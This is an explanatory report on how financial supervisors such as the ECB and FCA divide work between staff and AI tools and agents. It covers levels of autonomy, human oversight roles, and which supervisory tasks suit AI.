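# How humans and AI systems divide the work of financial supervision and regulation

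## What financial supervisors do and how much of it can be delegated

Financial supervision is how public authorities check that banks, insurers, investment firms and markets follow the rules and can survive their own mistakes. Regulation sets the rules, and supervision applies them to particular firms. Supervisors have long used statistical models to analyse data. More recently they have started using artificial intelligence (AI) that reads and writes text, and some plan systems that would carry out parts of supervision on their own. Technology that an authority uses in its own work is usually called suptech. How much work an authority can delegate to it depends on what the work involves.

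### Three branches of supervision

Microprudential supervision means overseeing the soundness and risk management of individual firms. For example, a supervisor may find that a bank underestimates its likely loan losses and require it to hold more capital.

Macroprudential policy aims to prevent and contain crises of the financial system as a whole. Its best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, which the authority makes all banks build up in good times and releases in a downturn so that they can keep lending. Macroprudential policy is a separate branch because actions that are prudent for one bank can harm others. A bank that sells assets to protect itself may be acting sensibly while it pushes down prices for every other bank.

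Conduct supervisors oversee how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, might ask a lender to show why it treated two similar customers differently, or look into a suspected insider trade.

Different authorities often hold these powers. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, received 416 whistleblowing reports in 2025, according to its annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026). It had to set 251 of them aside, mostly because they concerned matters it does not oversee, such as consumer protection.

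### One bank's supervisory year

Supervisory work consists of gathering, judging and deciding. Gathering means obtaining information and making sure it is accurate. Judging means working out what the information implies about the bank. Deciding means committing the authority to an action that affects the bank.

A hypothetical bank has lent heavily against office buildings and is large enough to be among the 113 banking groups that the ECB supervised directly in January 2025. A Joint Supervisory Team, with staff from the ECB and national authorities, monitors the bank all year and sends it a simplified plan of the coming year's supervisory activities.

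*Data collection (gathering).* The bank files standard returns on its capital, loans and liquidity, and answers extra data requests.

*Checking (gathering, with some judging).* Supervisors look for errors and inconsistencies in the figures banks report. The ECB traced the persistent ones mainly to misread reporting requirements, IT faults and human error. Since June 2025 it has also collected banks' explanations for significant revisions to their figures. Checking is not purely mechanical, because someone has to judge whether those explanations are believable.

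*Risk assessment (judging).* In the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the team scores the bank on its business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity. Stress tests, which estimate the bank's losses in an imagined recession, feed into the result. The team does not examine everything every year, and deciding what to leave for later is an important judgement. In 2025 the ECB applied a multi-year approach to 75% of the elements of the assessment, which frees time for the office loans.

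*Inspection (gathering and judging).* Inspectors then go into the bank. The ECB launched 163 on-site inspections in 2025, along with 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Inspectors found that weak collateral valuation and warning systems made some banks slow to notice borrowers in trouble. A bank's returns would be unlikely to reveal that problem, since the bank fills them in from the same systems.

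*Findings (judging).* Inspectors write up the weaknesses they find and grade their severity. Model investigations in 2025 produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them high-severity. The supervisory team follows up with non-binding recommendations or formal requirements.

*Decision (deciding).* In the autumn the bank receives a SREP decision, which sets its capital requirement and lists its most serious shortcomings. The ECB's Supervisory Board drafts the decision, which takes effect unless the Governing Council, the ECB's top body, objects. According to the ECB's description of the method, the decision also affects how often and how deeply supervisors examine the bank afterwards.

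*Enforcement (judging, then deciding).* If the bank misses a deadline, the ECB must establish that a breach occurred and then choose a response. In 2025 it imposed six financial penalties totalling about €8.8 million. One was a €187,650 penalty for a bank that had missed a deadline for improving how it identified climate and nature-related risks. The law firm Jones Day, in *ECB Climate-Related Enforcement*, called this penalty the ECB's first disclosed climate-related one and interpreted it as a shift from asking for remedies to enforcing them.

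*Appeal (judging, then deciding).* The bank can challenge the decision in the EU courts or ask the Administrative Board of Review, whose members are independent of the ECB, to review it. The Board hears the bank and proposes an outcome. It gave five opinions in 2025, and each proposed a new decision with the same content as the original.

In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) place the limit of delegation roughly between gathering information and judging it. They class collecting, validating and cross-checking data as routine work that supervisors must get through before they can apply their expertise. They expect AI to run some processes from end to end where no professional judgement is needed, but they expect people to keep making every critical decision even in the long term, partly because supervisors will probably never have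 data detailed enough to automate the whole process. These expectations are based on reviews of how national supervisors perform, not on test results.

The boundary is also less clear than that, because some decisions are fairly routine. Since January 2026 the ECB has run a fast track for standard securitisations, deals in which a bank passes credit risk on a pool of loans to investors. The bank fills in a fixed template, unusual deals get a fuller review, and the ECB checks a sample afterwards. The process involves no AI, but one could imagine delegating this sort of decision. How often a type of decision comes up is a poor guide to whether it is routine enough to delegate. Almost half of the ECB's 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025 concerned the suitability of directors and senior managers, and the ECB had concerns about the candidate in roughly 41% of its assessments.

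### Predictive models, language models and agents

"AI" covers systems that fail in quite different ways, so it matters which kind an authority has in mind.

A predictive model learns from past cases with known outcomes and gives a number or a label to a new case. An early-warning model, for example, learns from the accounts of banks that failed and banks that survived, and can then estimate the chance that another bank will fail. Other models flag unusual transactions or group firms by risk. Each model does one job, and supervisors can count its errors, such as missed bank failures and false alarms. It can also become less accurate as conditions change from those in the data it learned from.

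A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in response to requests. It can summarise an inspection file or compare a bank's internal policy with the rules. It can handle a much wider range of tasks, but its mistakes are harder to spot. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned from executive director Sheldon Mills, points out that the model can write something plausible but false and can give different answers to similar questions. Inconsistency does little harm in a first draft, but it is harder to defend when an authority or a firm has to show that it treated similar cases alike.

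An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Most current agents are language models connected to tools they have permission to use, such as a database or an email account. One of those tools may be a predictive model. Mills complains that sellers apply the word "agent" loosely, even to old rule-based software, and offers a usable test of whether the software works out for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

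The length of the tasks AI agents can finish is growing fast. Mills cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In March 2024, leading models completed about half of the software tasks that would take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they completed about half of those that would take 12 hours. A supervisor would want a much higher success rate, and software tasks have clearer right answers than judgements about a bank's governance.

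How much an agent should do alone is a separate question from how much it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. Developers may require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or may let a program that can only call a calculator run all day without anyone watching it.

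### Five roles for the human

The level of delegation is how much of a task the AI does before a person must act. Engineers have graded this for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* quotes from a similar ten-level scale. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 9 it informs the human only if it decides to. The ECB's Governing Council already works much like the human at level 6 because it can object to a draft, although the draft comes from people.

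Mills uses a newer scale with five levels, each named after the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. He credits it to Feng and colleagues, whose essay defines each level in full.

Brokers and trading venues in the EU and the UK must tell the authority when they suspect that someone has traded on inside information or manipulated a price. For example, a broker might report that a client who rarely trades bought a large block of shares two days before a takeover bid became public. An analyst at the authority can close the report, ask for more information or refer it to investigators. The table applies the definitions of Feng and colleagues to this invented case to show how they differ.

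| Human role | What the AI does with the report | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises the report or fetches the client's past trades when asked | Plans the review, weighs the evidence, closes or refers |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works through the trading history while the analyst does other parts | Edits the plan, divides the work, can take over any part at any time |
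| Consultant | Leads the review and asks for advice, for example on whether such a purchase is odd for this kind of client | Gives guidance and requests changes; can pause the review but may be unable to edit it or take it over |
| Approver | Does the whole review and stops only when stuck or before actions that need a signature | Approves or rejects those actions |
| Observer | Closes or refers the report alone and keeps a log | Reads the log; can only switch the whole system off |

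Mills departs from the original in his executive summary, where the consultant is the AI, which compares options and recommends while the human decides. In the body of his review, as in the original, the consultant is the human and the AI leads. The inconsistency may come from the word "consultant", which can describe either party. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents two scales side by side, one with a level called "AI as a consultant", where the AI acts only when a person calls on it, and one with "user as a consultant", where the agent takes the initiative. The two readings differ greatly in the takeover case, where the analyst either decides every report or comments on a review that the agent is running.

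The observer's role also differs. Mills has in mind a person who sets limits in advance and steps in when the system exceeds them. The observer in Feng and colleagues' essay cannot give input or change the agent's course, except by switching it off in an emergency. An authority that says its staff "observe" an agent should specify which role it means.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. Operators meet that condition almost automatically, but approvers meet it only for the actions that someone has put on the approval list. If the list includes referrals to investigators but not closures, the analyst will never see the suspicious trades that the agent wrongly dismissed, and those errors are the least likely to be discovered another way. Feng and colleagues also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, a concern related to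 automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Feng and colleagues suggest the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role for large numbers of low-stakes choices. They see a case for the observer role mainly in closed test environments, or where human involvement would demonstrably make the result worse. Mills expects automation in retail finance to depend on risk, with more of it where a task is routine and easy to reverse. Trading reports are hard to place under either rule. They can be numerous and repetitive, which favours more delegation, but wrongly closing a case may let an insider dealer go, and the evidence may be stale by the time anyone reopens it.

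### Who does the work, who decides and who answers for it

Supervisors separated these three questions long ago, although people often treat them as one when they argue about AI. For the bank with the office loans, the supervisory team does the work. The Supervisory Board and the Governing Council take the decision, but on many lesser matters a head of unit decides under delegated powers. Heads of unit took 1,395 of the ECB's 2,549 decisions in 2025. The ECB as an institution answers for the result, to the bank through review and the courts, and to the European Parliament, where the Supervisory Board's chair appeared at three regular public hearings that year. It also answers for the 128 cases in which it approved an operation, such as opening a branch, by letting the legal deadline pass without objecting.

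The five roles describe how the work is shared and, towards the upper end, who in effect decides, but not who is accountable for the decision. An analyst acting as an operator has the AI do some of the reading and does everything else as before. When the analyst is a consultant, the agent does most of the work, and its account of the evidence may settle the matter before anyone formally decides. Requiring a person's signature would formally keep the decision with that person, but whether they actually make it depends on what they saw and had time to check.

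Responsibility does not move to the software at any level, though it gets harder to trace. Mills expects this to get harder still as models change over time and firms rely more on outside suppliers. No firm that contributed to his review asked to change the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for parts of a firm's business, but many were still working out how to comply with it as they automate. His evidence comes from firms, but he also recommends that the FCA build its own AI-enabled supervision, which would face the same difficulty. If an agent closes the takeover report and the client turns out to have had inside information, the official who must explain the closure may have approved the agent's limits months earlier and never seen the case.

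## AI systems in use at supervisory authorities

The ECB and the FCA have publicly described which AI systems they use and which they are still building. Most of the systems in use find, translate or summarise material for a supervisor, who then makes the assessment. In October 2026, the FCA was still developing an agent to help it monitor wholesale markets, where professional firms trade with each other. Both authorities are large and can build their own software, so their plans are a poor guide to what smaller authorities do.

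### The ECB's tools for searching and reading

The ECB set up a technology division within banking supervision in 2020, and in 2024 it encouraged its supervisory teams to experiment with AI. In his Lisbon speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (2025), Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on the Supervisory Board, described how the ECB chose what to build. Several years earlier, it had collected more than 100 ideas from its departments, grouped them, and started with those it thought most useful.

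| Tool | What the software does | What the supervisor still does |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Holds supervisory data in one place so that staff can combine datasets | Chooses the data and interprets the result |
| Athena | Searches millions of pages, summarises the main points and shows its sources | Checks the sources and works out what they mean for the bank |
| Delphi | Puts market indicators and social media information about banks on one dashboard | Decides whether a warning deserves follow-up |
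| Medusa | Searches and analyses documents on supervisory findings and measures | Writes the findings and decides what the bank must do |
| Heimdall | Reads questionnaires about proposed directors and managers, translates them and highlights passages | Assesses the candidate |
| Navi | Draws the ownership and funding links within and between groups | Judges whether the links create a risk |

The right-hand column is partly inference. Machado says explicitly that Heimdall does not make decisions, but he says of the other tools only that AI supports supervisors and does not replace their judgement.

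Some of these tools involve less AI than their inclusion in a speech about AI might suggest. Agora is a data store. In October 2025 the ECB was still working on letting supervisors query it in plain English instead of code. Navi, as Machado describes it, draws diagrams of relationships that would be hard to see in a spreadsheet. Both may be very useful, but supervisors who use them delegate very little judgement.

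Supervisors and data scientists can also build their own tools in the Virtual Lab, a shared cloud workspace, and pass them on to other teams. Every AI use, even a prototype, must first go through an internal assessment of its operational risks. The ECB is building what Machado calls a supervisory cockpit, a single view that would bring together the dashboards, documents and AI assistants.

Heimdall can influence a decision without making it. The ECB makes so many decisions on directors and senior managers that saving even a little time on each questionnaire would add up. Suppose a candidate mentions, in an answer about outside interests, that he owns part of a company that borrows from the bank. The assessor will probably ask about this if Heimdall highlights the sentence, but otherwise will notice it only by reading the rest of the form. The assessor makes the decision in both cases, but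 an assessor who reads only the highlights relies on evidence the software selected. Machado does not specify whether assessors still read the whole form.

Athena has the same weakness, and showing its sources only partly solves it. Machado's answer to confident errors in language model output is to keep the evidence one click away. A supervisor who doubts a claim in a summary can open the document and see whether it supports the claim. The links are less useful for catching omissions, because they don't point to passages the summary left out.

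Machado wants human understanding and judgement to be central to any material output that affects a bank, and not "merely 'in the loop'". This standard is stricter than requiring a signature, but it leaves the ECB to decide which outputs are material. A draft capital requirement is clearly material. A summary that a supervisor read months earlier and only half remembers when drafting the requirement is harder to classify, although it may affect the bank just as much.

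He also worries that supervisors will get used to accepting AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. The ECB is responding with training, places to experiment safely and a culture in which colleagues question each other's work. These measures seem sensible, but the ECB could not tell from any of them whether its staff were losing that ability.

The last risk Machado lists arises because banks increasingly draft their submissions with AI and supervisors increasingly use AI to review them. In the earlier example of a bank that has lent heavily against office buildings, the bank's language model could turn poor property valuations into a well-organised account of how carefully the bank manages its loans, and the ECB's model could then summarise that account accurately. The valuations would still be wrong even though neither model had made a mistake. Machado recommends that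 supervisors sample the raw data, compare what banks write with independent indicators, and be suspicious of anything that looks too neat. These checks take up some of the time that the tools are supposed to save.

British figures suggest that supervisors should expect this problem at euro area banks, though it is unclear how common it is there. In a 2026 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 86% of the 196 respondents reported using AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. The results describe only the firms that took part, and firms that use AI may have been more inclined to respond.

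### What the FCA already uses

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025) that the authority was testing large language models to analyse text in supervision and in authorisations, where it decides whether a firm may operate. She hoped the models would help staff make decisions and raise concerns faster without lowering quality.

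Two other systems were already in use in July 2025. Predictive AI gave staff in the FCA's supervision hub relevant information in real time. AI voice bots spoke to consumers who had contacted the wrong body and directed them to the right one, such as the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against firms.

The voice bots are the simplest of these systems but probably have the most autonomy, because a person could hardly approve each sentence before the caller hears it. The FCA can accept this because the task is narrow and most errors are easy to fix. A caller sent to the wrong place can usually try again. The document tools are much more capable and work on more serious matters, but a supervisor is supposed to read what they produce.

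The FCA's work programme for 2026/27 extends the document tools. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that the programme includes an internal tool to speed up authorisations and generative AI to review documents, with people still making the regulatory decisions. The FCA also wants AI to improve triage, which means sorting the information that firms send in by how urgently it needs review. A submission ranked low may wait for months. If software sets the order and staff never reach the end of the list, the ranking in effect determines which submissions go unread.

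### The market first responder agent

In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (June 2026), Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said the authority was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, and Rathi wanted to use that data alongside supervisory judgement to tackle market abuse faster.

Four months later, in Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), the FCA announced that it intended to become an "agentic regulator". The "market first responder agent" would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report their trades to the FCA, according to a law firm's article in the National Law Review (2026). The aim was to give supervisors more time for complex work. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* adds that the FCA wants to automate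 more of its supervisory work and intervene more quickly when it finds a possible problem.

The agent was still under development, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), which dates the speech to 19 October. The FCA was still recruiting a head of agentic AI and data science research, whose job includes model governance. Applications had closed the day before the speech, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026).

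It is unclear what the agent will do, because descriptions of it differ. Investment firms send the FCA transaction reports, which record details of each trade such as the price, the time and the parties. EconoTimes describes a tool for supervising these reports, which could mean only checking them for errors. Rathi talks about market abuse, which would mean searching the reports for suspicious trades. The Paypers writes that the agent will supervise the firms themselves, which could cover much more.

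How much the FCA should delegate depends heavily on which of these it has in mind. If a small broker had been recording its trades in the wrong time zone, an agent could spot the pattern, write to the broker and check the corrected reports. If the agent were wrong, the broker would lose an hour or two proving it. Wrongly dismissing a suspicious purchase made before a takeover bid, as in the earlier example, would be much harder to correct. An authority could reasonably let an agent handle the time zone problem alone but require a person to review the purchase.

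Neither Rathi nor the press reports of Rusu's speech specify whether the agent could contact a firm or close an alert without a person's approval. The term "first responder" leaves this unclear. It suggests that someone else takes over later, but first responders such as ambulance crews also decide whether a patient needs to go to hospital.

The FCA's two headline numbers also measure different things. The billion rows a day come from its large data sets in general, while the agent will cover smaller firms, which presumably produce only part of that data. The larger number still helps show what human supervision of such a system could require. Suppose software flags one row in every million, or 1,000 a day. If an analyst can properly review 20 alerts a day, the FCA would need 50 analysts for this alone. If the software flags one row in every ten million, five analysts would be enough, but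 they would no longer see 900 of the rows flagged each day at the higher rate.

Whoever sets the alert threshold makes many decisions at once, even if a person reviews every alert. Mills recognises part of this problem. The National Law Review quotes his review as saying that the FCA will need to calibrate its "supervisory tolerances, materiality thresholds and risk appetite". He is concerned that closer monitoring could discourage firms from innovating or taking sensible risks. Thresholds that trigger alerts too easily would do that and also give analysts more alerts than they can handle.

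### The Mills Review's agentic supervisory model

The first responder agent is one tool for one set of firms. The Mills Review's sixth recommendation is that the FCA build and adopt an "agentic supervisory model" for the whole financial system.

Mills observes that many firms may come to rely on the same AI models, data and suppliers. A fault in a widely used model could then affect all of them at once, and AI agents at different firms could react to each other in ways that nobody planned. The FCA would not detect these problems by supervising each firm separately, so Mills wants it to add system-wide monitoring that uses AI to find patterns no single firm can see.

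Suppose five lenders screen loan applications with the same supplier's model, and an update makes the model stricter with self-employed applicants. Each lender notices a small fall in approvals and attributes it to the economy. Only an authority with data from all five could see that the falls began on the same day. To find the cause, it would also need to know which lenders used the model. Better software would not help much if the FCA did not collect that information.

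Mills's proposal is less radical than the word "agentic" suggests. He defines the model as an AI-enabled approach that "supports and enhances human supervision", so the FCA could adopt it without letting any agent take a decision. But he calls the model a necessity for the FCA, and he told the Financial Times that "it is an arms race", as PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports.

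The FCA seems to have accepted the recommendation. According to The Paypers, it is building six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work. The exception appears to be a new public-interest service to help people manage their finances, for which the FCA will use existing projects instead. But the recommendation is so broad that accepting it does not commit the FCA to much. The FCA could cite the first responder agent as a first step, even though an agent that reads trade reports from small firms would not detect the lending problem above.

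Some of the more routine preparation is further along. In August 2026 the FCA launched a service that lets firms' software read its rulebook directly, and it is working on similar connections for collecting data from firms. These could make supervision by AI more reliable, because software makes fewer mistakes with data in a fixed format than with figures it has to extract from a document.

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already has a tool that scans public tenders for signs that bidders have secretly coordinated their offers. Its plan for 2026–27 includes custom-built agents to detect harm to consumers on a large scale. According to the National Law Review, the CMA's position is that such technology complements legal and economic analysis and does not replace it. Screening for bid-rigging is relatively safe to delegate because a suspicious pattern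 only starts an investigation, and the CMA then has to find evidence that the bidders colluded.

### Sixty thousand more firms to supervise

The FCA has a practical reason to hurry because it expects to take over the anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 businesses and sole practitioners, many of them accountants and lawyers, between autumn 2028 and about 2030. Professional bodies and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, supervise them now. The FCA already regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*, so the number of firms it oversees would more than double.

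The FCA is building AI tools for this work but has given little detail about them. PYMNTS expects software that reads firms' filings, ranks the firms by risk and directs investigators to the worst offenders. It also cites figures from the consultancy FTI Consulting showing that only 24% of the accountancy firms and 29% of the legal firms that supervisors assessed in 2024–25 fully complied with the money-laundering rules.

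These figures may exaggerate the problem if supervisors chose to assess firms that already looked risky. But if they are even roughly right, more than 40,000 of the 60,000 businesses would be breaking at least one rule, and a tool that only separated compliant firms from non-compliant ones would give investigators a list far too long to use. The FCA needs a tool that can distinguish firms that help criminals hide money from firms with an out-of-date policy document, even though the firms helping criminals may well have better paperwork.

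A ranking is also hard to improve if investigators visit only the firms at the top of the list, because they will learn how often the software raises a false alarm but not how many serious cases it ranked near the bottom. They could find out by also visiting some low-ranked firms chosen at random, but visits are scarce and most of these firms would turn out to be fine, so a busy authority would be tempted to drop the check. The FCA could use the time before the handover starts to test a ranking against the results of the existing supervisors' inspections.

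### Claimed benefits and how to measure them

Almost everything known about these tools comes from officials of the authorities that built them, or from law firms and trade publications reporting what the officials said. The officials know their programmes best but have good reasons to present them favourably, so their descriptions of what a tool does are probably more reliable than their assessments of how well it works.

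Machado thinks the main benefit of AI has been quality. It saves time, but he considers it more important that supervisors can read far more material and connect more sources. He gives no figures for these benefits, for how many supervisors use the tools, or for how often the output is wrong. Rathi and Rusu likewise give no measured results for the FCA's supervisory tools in their speeches of June 2026 and July 2025. Searching millions of pages very likely helps supervisors to some extent, but these accounts don't show whether the tools save an hour a week or a day a week, or whether supervisors find more problems as a result.

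Machado also expects AI to make supervision more consistent, since the same question put to the same data should produce similar answers for different banks. This is plausible, although language models sometimes answer the same question differently. A shared tool can also spread errors more widely. A supervisor who misreads a guideline affects the few banks she works on, but if Athena kept putting an outdated guideline at the top of its results, it could mislead the teams for all the banking groups that the ECB supervises directly.

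The FCA comes closest to a performance claim in its work on payments. Rathi has said that new analytics under test identify money-laundering risks faster than earlier rule-based systems, according to Retail Banker International. Speed alone is not enough to judge the new analytics, because a faster system may also raise more false alarms. Suppose the old system flags a criminal's account after ten days, along with 100 innocent accounts, and the new one flags it after four days, along with 1,000 innocent ones. Investigators using the new system may take longer to reach the criminal because they have so many more accounts to check. A fair test would compare the systems' speed at the same number of false alarms.

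Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2026 that financial crime costs the UK about £15 billion a year, and gave this as a reason for investing in the FCA's own AI, Legal 500 reports. The figure doesn't measure how much of that crime the FCA's tools could prevent.

Better evidence would not be very hard to collect for most of these systems. For Heimdall, the ECB could ask experienced assessors to read a random sample of complete questionnaires without the highlights and count the important passages that the software missed. For Athena, the ECB could record how often supervisors open the sources behind a summary, which would show whether they check the summaries at all. Delphi would be harder to test. The ECB could compare its warnings with what later happened to each bank, but few large banks get into serious trouble in any year, so a convincing result might take a decade. For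 the first responder agent, the FCA would need analysts to re-examine a random sample of the trades that the agent passed over, because the alerts they normally see can reveal only false alarms.

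## Theory of which supervisory tasks suit AI

Authorities have published few measurements of how well their AI tools work, so they have to rely partly on theory when deciding which tasks to delegate to them. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI suits the routine supervision of individual firms but could do harm in macroprudential policy, especially in a crisis. They define AI as an algorithm that pursues a goal as a person otherwise would, and they include systems that only recommend actions.

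### The six criteria

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions to ask about any task that an authority might give to AI.

- *Data.* Does the AI have enough data to learn from, or does the right decision also depend on things that no training dataset contains?
- *Mutability.* Must the AI obey a fixed set of rules, or does the regulator change the rules in response to events?
- *Objectives.* Can people give the AI clear objectives and monitor its actions against them?
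- *Authority.* Could one official take the decision, does a committee have to approve it, or do many bodies share it?
- *Responsibility.* Can the authorities trace misconduct and assign responsibility for damage to particular people?
- *Consequences.* Would a mistake be small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

They frame the question of responsibility mainly around private firms, because a bank whose AI breaks the law can claim that nobody intended it. For an authority's own AI, the question is who is responsible for a wrong decision. They then rate seven groups of tasks.

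| Task | Data | Mutability of rules | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
| Crime and terrorism | Limited | Very low | Mostly clear | Multiple | Moderate | Moderate |
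| Attacks by other states | Limited | Full | Complex | Multiple and international | Moderate | Very severe |
| Resolving a small failed bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Resolving a large failed bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
| Global systemic crises | Very rare or none | Full | Complex and conflicting | Multiple and international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

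These ratings are judgements by the two economists, who give no weights or cut-off for combining them. This hardly matters at the top and bottom of the table, where all six answers support the same conclusion. It matters more for a small failed bank, where data are limited and the rules can partly change but the objectives are clear and mistakes are tolerable, so an authority could use that row to argue for or against delegation.

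Data, mutability and objectives mostly affect whether an AI can learn a task, while authority, responsibility and consequences have more to do with whether a supervisor should let it try. A better model might learn from less data, but a mistake in a global crisis would be no less damaging.

### A lending limit and a failing bank

Suppose banks may not lend more than a quarter of their capital to any one borrower, and an AI checks their quarterly returns and loan contracts for breaches. Data are ample because every bank files quarterly and supervisors have classified years of returns. The limit rarely changes, and never without notice. The objective is clear, since anyone can check whether a loan exceeds the limit. One official has the authority to write to the bank. Responsibility is mostly clear too, because the bank answers for its figures and the official answers for the letter. The consequences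 of a mistake are usually small. A wrongly accused bank sends a correction, and a breach that the AI misses will probably still be there to find next quarter.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to take over much of this work. Once an AI supervisor can explain its decisions, they see no reason in principle why it could not also make enforcement decisions. Dohotaru and colleagues expect a more limited role for AI, with people still making every critical decision.

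Now suppose the bank with the office loans is failing. Depositors are withdrawing their money on a Thursday, and the authorities need a plan before markets open on Monday. They have to resolve the bank, which means taking control of it and then selling, restructuring or closing it.

The data are poor because the country may have seen only one or two failures of this size, probably with different causes and under different rules. The rules can also change over a weekend, as they did in Switzerland when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a legal study by Pistor, who found that politicians and courts accept suspending a law that blocks the most effective way out of a crisis.

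The objectives conflict, since a guarantee for every depositor would calm the panic but expose taxpayers to the bank's losses. Someone has to decide how much of that risk to accept, and nobody has sole authority to do so. The supervisor, the central bank and the finance ministry all take part, perhaps with foreign counterparts. Ministers usually lead because only they have the legitimacy to bypass the law or move large sums between groups of people. Responsibility is hard to assign afterwards, since each body can say that it relied on another. A mistake has severe consequences, because depositors at other banks may start withdrawing their money too.

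Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could still help that weekend by comparing many ways of resolving a bank, looking for the cheapest, and running scenarios much faster than human experts. It could also combine data held by several authorities. They object to letting AI make the decision, but they doubt that advice and decisions will stay separate once officials depend on its analysis.

### Why crises are hard to learn from

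Systemic crises are rare. A typical OECD country spends one year in 43 in such a crisis, according to Danielsson and Uthemann, who take the figure from Laeven and Valencia's database of banking crises. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has 38 members, so 50 years would give 1,900 country-years and about 44 crisis years.

Even 44 overstates the evidence, because many of those years come from the same few episodes, above all the crisis of 2008, which hit many countries at once. A three-year crisis in one country also counts three times. By comparison, the ECB took more than 44 decisions on individual banks in an average week of 2025.

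Danielsson (2025) points out in the conference slides *AI and financial stability* that financial data come mostly from ordinary conditions and reveal little about extremes, such as how far prices fall when someone has to sell a huge holding. More data from calm years would not fill that gap. Authorities also keep their data in separate systems and share little of it. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit (securities that banks build from pools of loans). Authorities have since made firms report many more of their trades, but the data are still kept separate.

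Each crisis is also partly unique. Danielsson and Uthemann find the same weaknesses behind all of them: heavy borrowing, a rush into the safest assets when trouble starts, and so little transparency that firms stop trusting each other. But an authority has to act on the details, which differ each time. Before 2008, banks turned risky mortgages into securities and kept the slices whose risk their models measured worst. It became clear only later which data would have revealed the danger.

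This is partly a selection effect. Supervisors usually act on dangers they recognise, so the crises that still happen tend to come from dangers nobody recognised. When supervisors prevent a crisis, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. An AI therefore learns almost entirely from past supervisory failures.

The uniqueness argument has limits, though. An AI that detects a rapid rise in borrowing might warn that a country is vulnerable even if it cannot predict what will set off the crisis. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024, final version 2025), Danielsson and Uthemann cite evidence that AI can predict crises more precisely than other methods. But they argue that this advantage may not extend to crises unlike earlier ones, and still conclude that AI will not help much with prediction or prevention. That conclusion seems stronger than their evidence,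 and tests on past data are a better way to settle the question.

Crises are also difficult for AI because the people involved work out their objectives only as they negotiate. Ministers, judges, bankers and central bankers arrive with different interests and with information they have kept confidential until then. Past crises are a poor guide to the objectives they will settle on, because the political situation was different. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and learns from a score, needs someone to define the score first.

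### Risk that market participants create themselves

A model can measure exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system, fairly well from past prices. Endogenous risk comes from how market participants react to each other, and it may stay invisible until they are under stress.

Suppose ten banks each hold assets of 100 and capital of 10, and must keep capital at 10% of assets. Prices fall by 1%, which leaves each bank with assets of 99 and capital of 9. To get back to 10%, each must sell assets worth 9 and use the money to repay debts. This works if only one bank does it. If all ten sell at once and push prices down by another 1%, each ends up with assets of 89.1 and capital of 8.1, and has to sell again. An AI that had learned from years when banks got into trouble one at a time would have good evidence that selling works for a single bank, but no evidence about what happens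 when all ten sell at once.

Regulation can strengthen this effect. According to Patria.cz's *Ve snaze eliminovat krize můžeme jejich pravděpodobnost zvyšovat*, a Czech summary of one of his columns, Danielsson argues that the rules require careful banks to reduce risk after a large shock, which means selling into falling markets. Most banks use standard models that identify the same risks in the same assets. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) says that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock. A shock that banks could absorb on a calm day may bring several down when money is already scarce.

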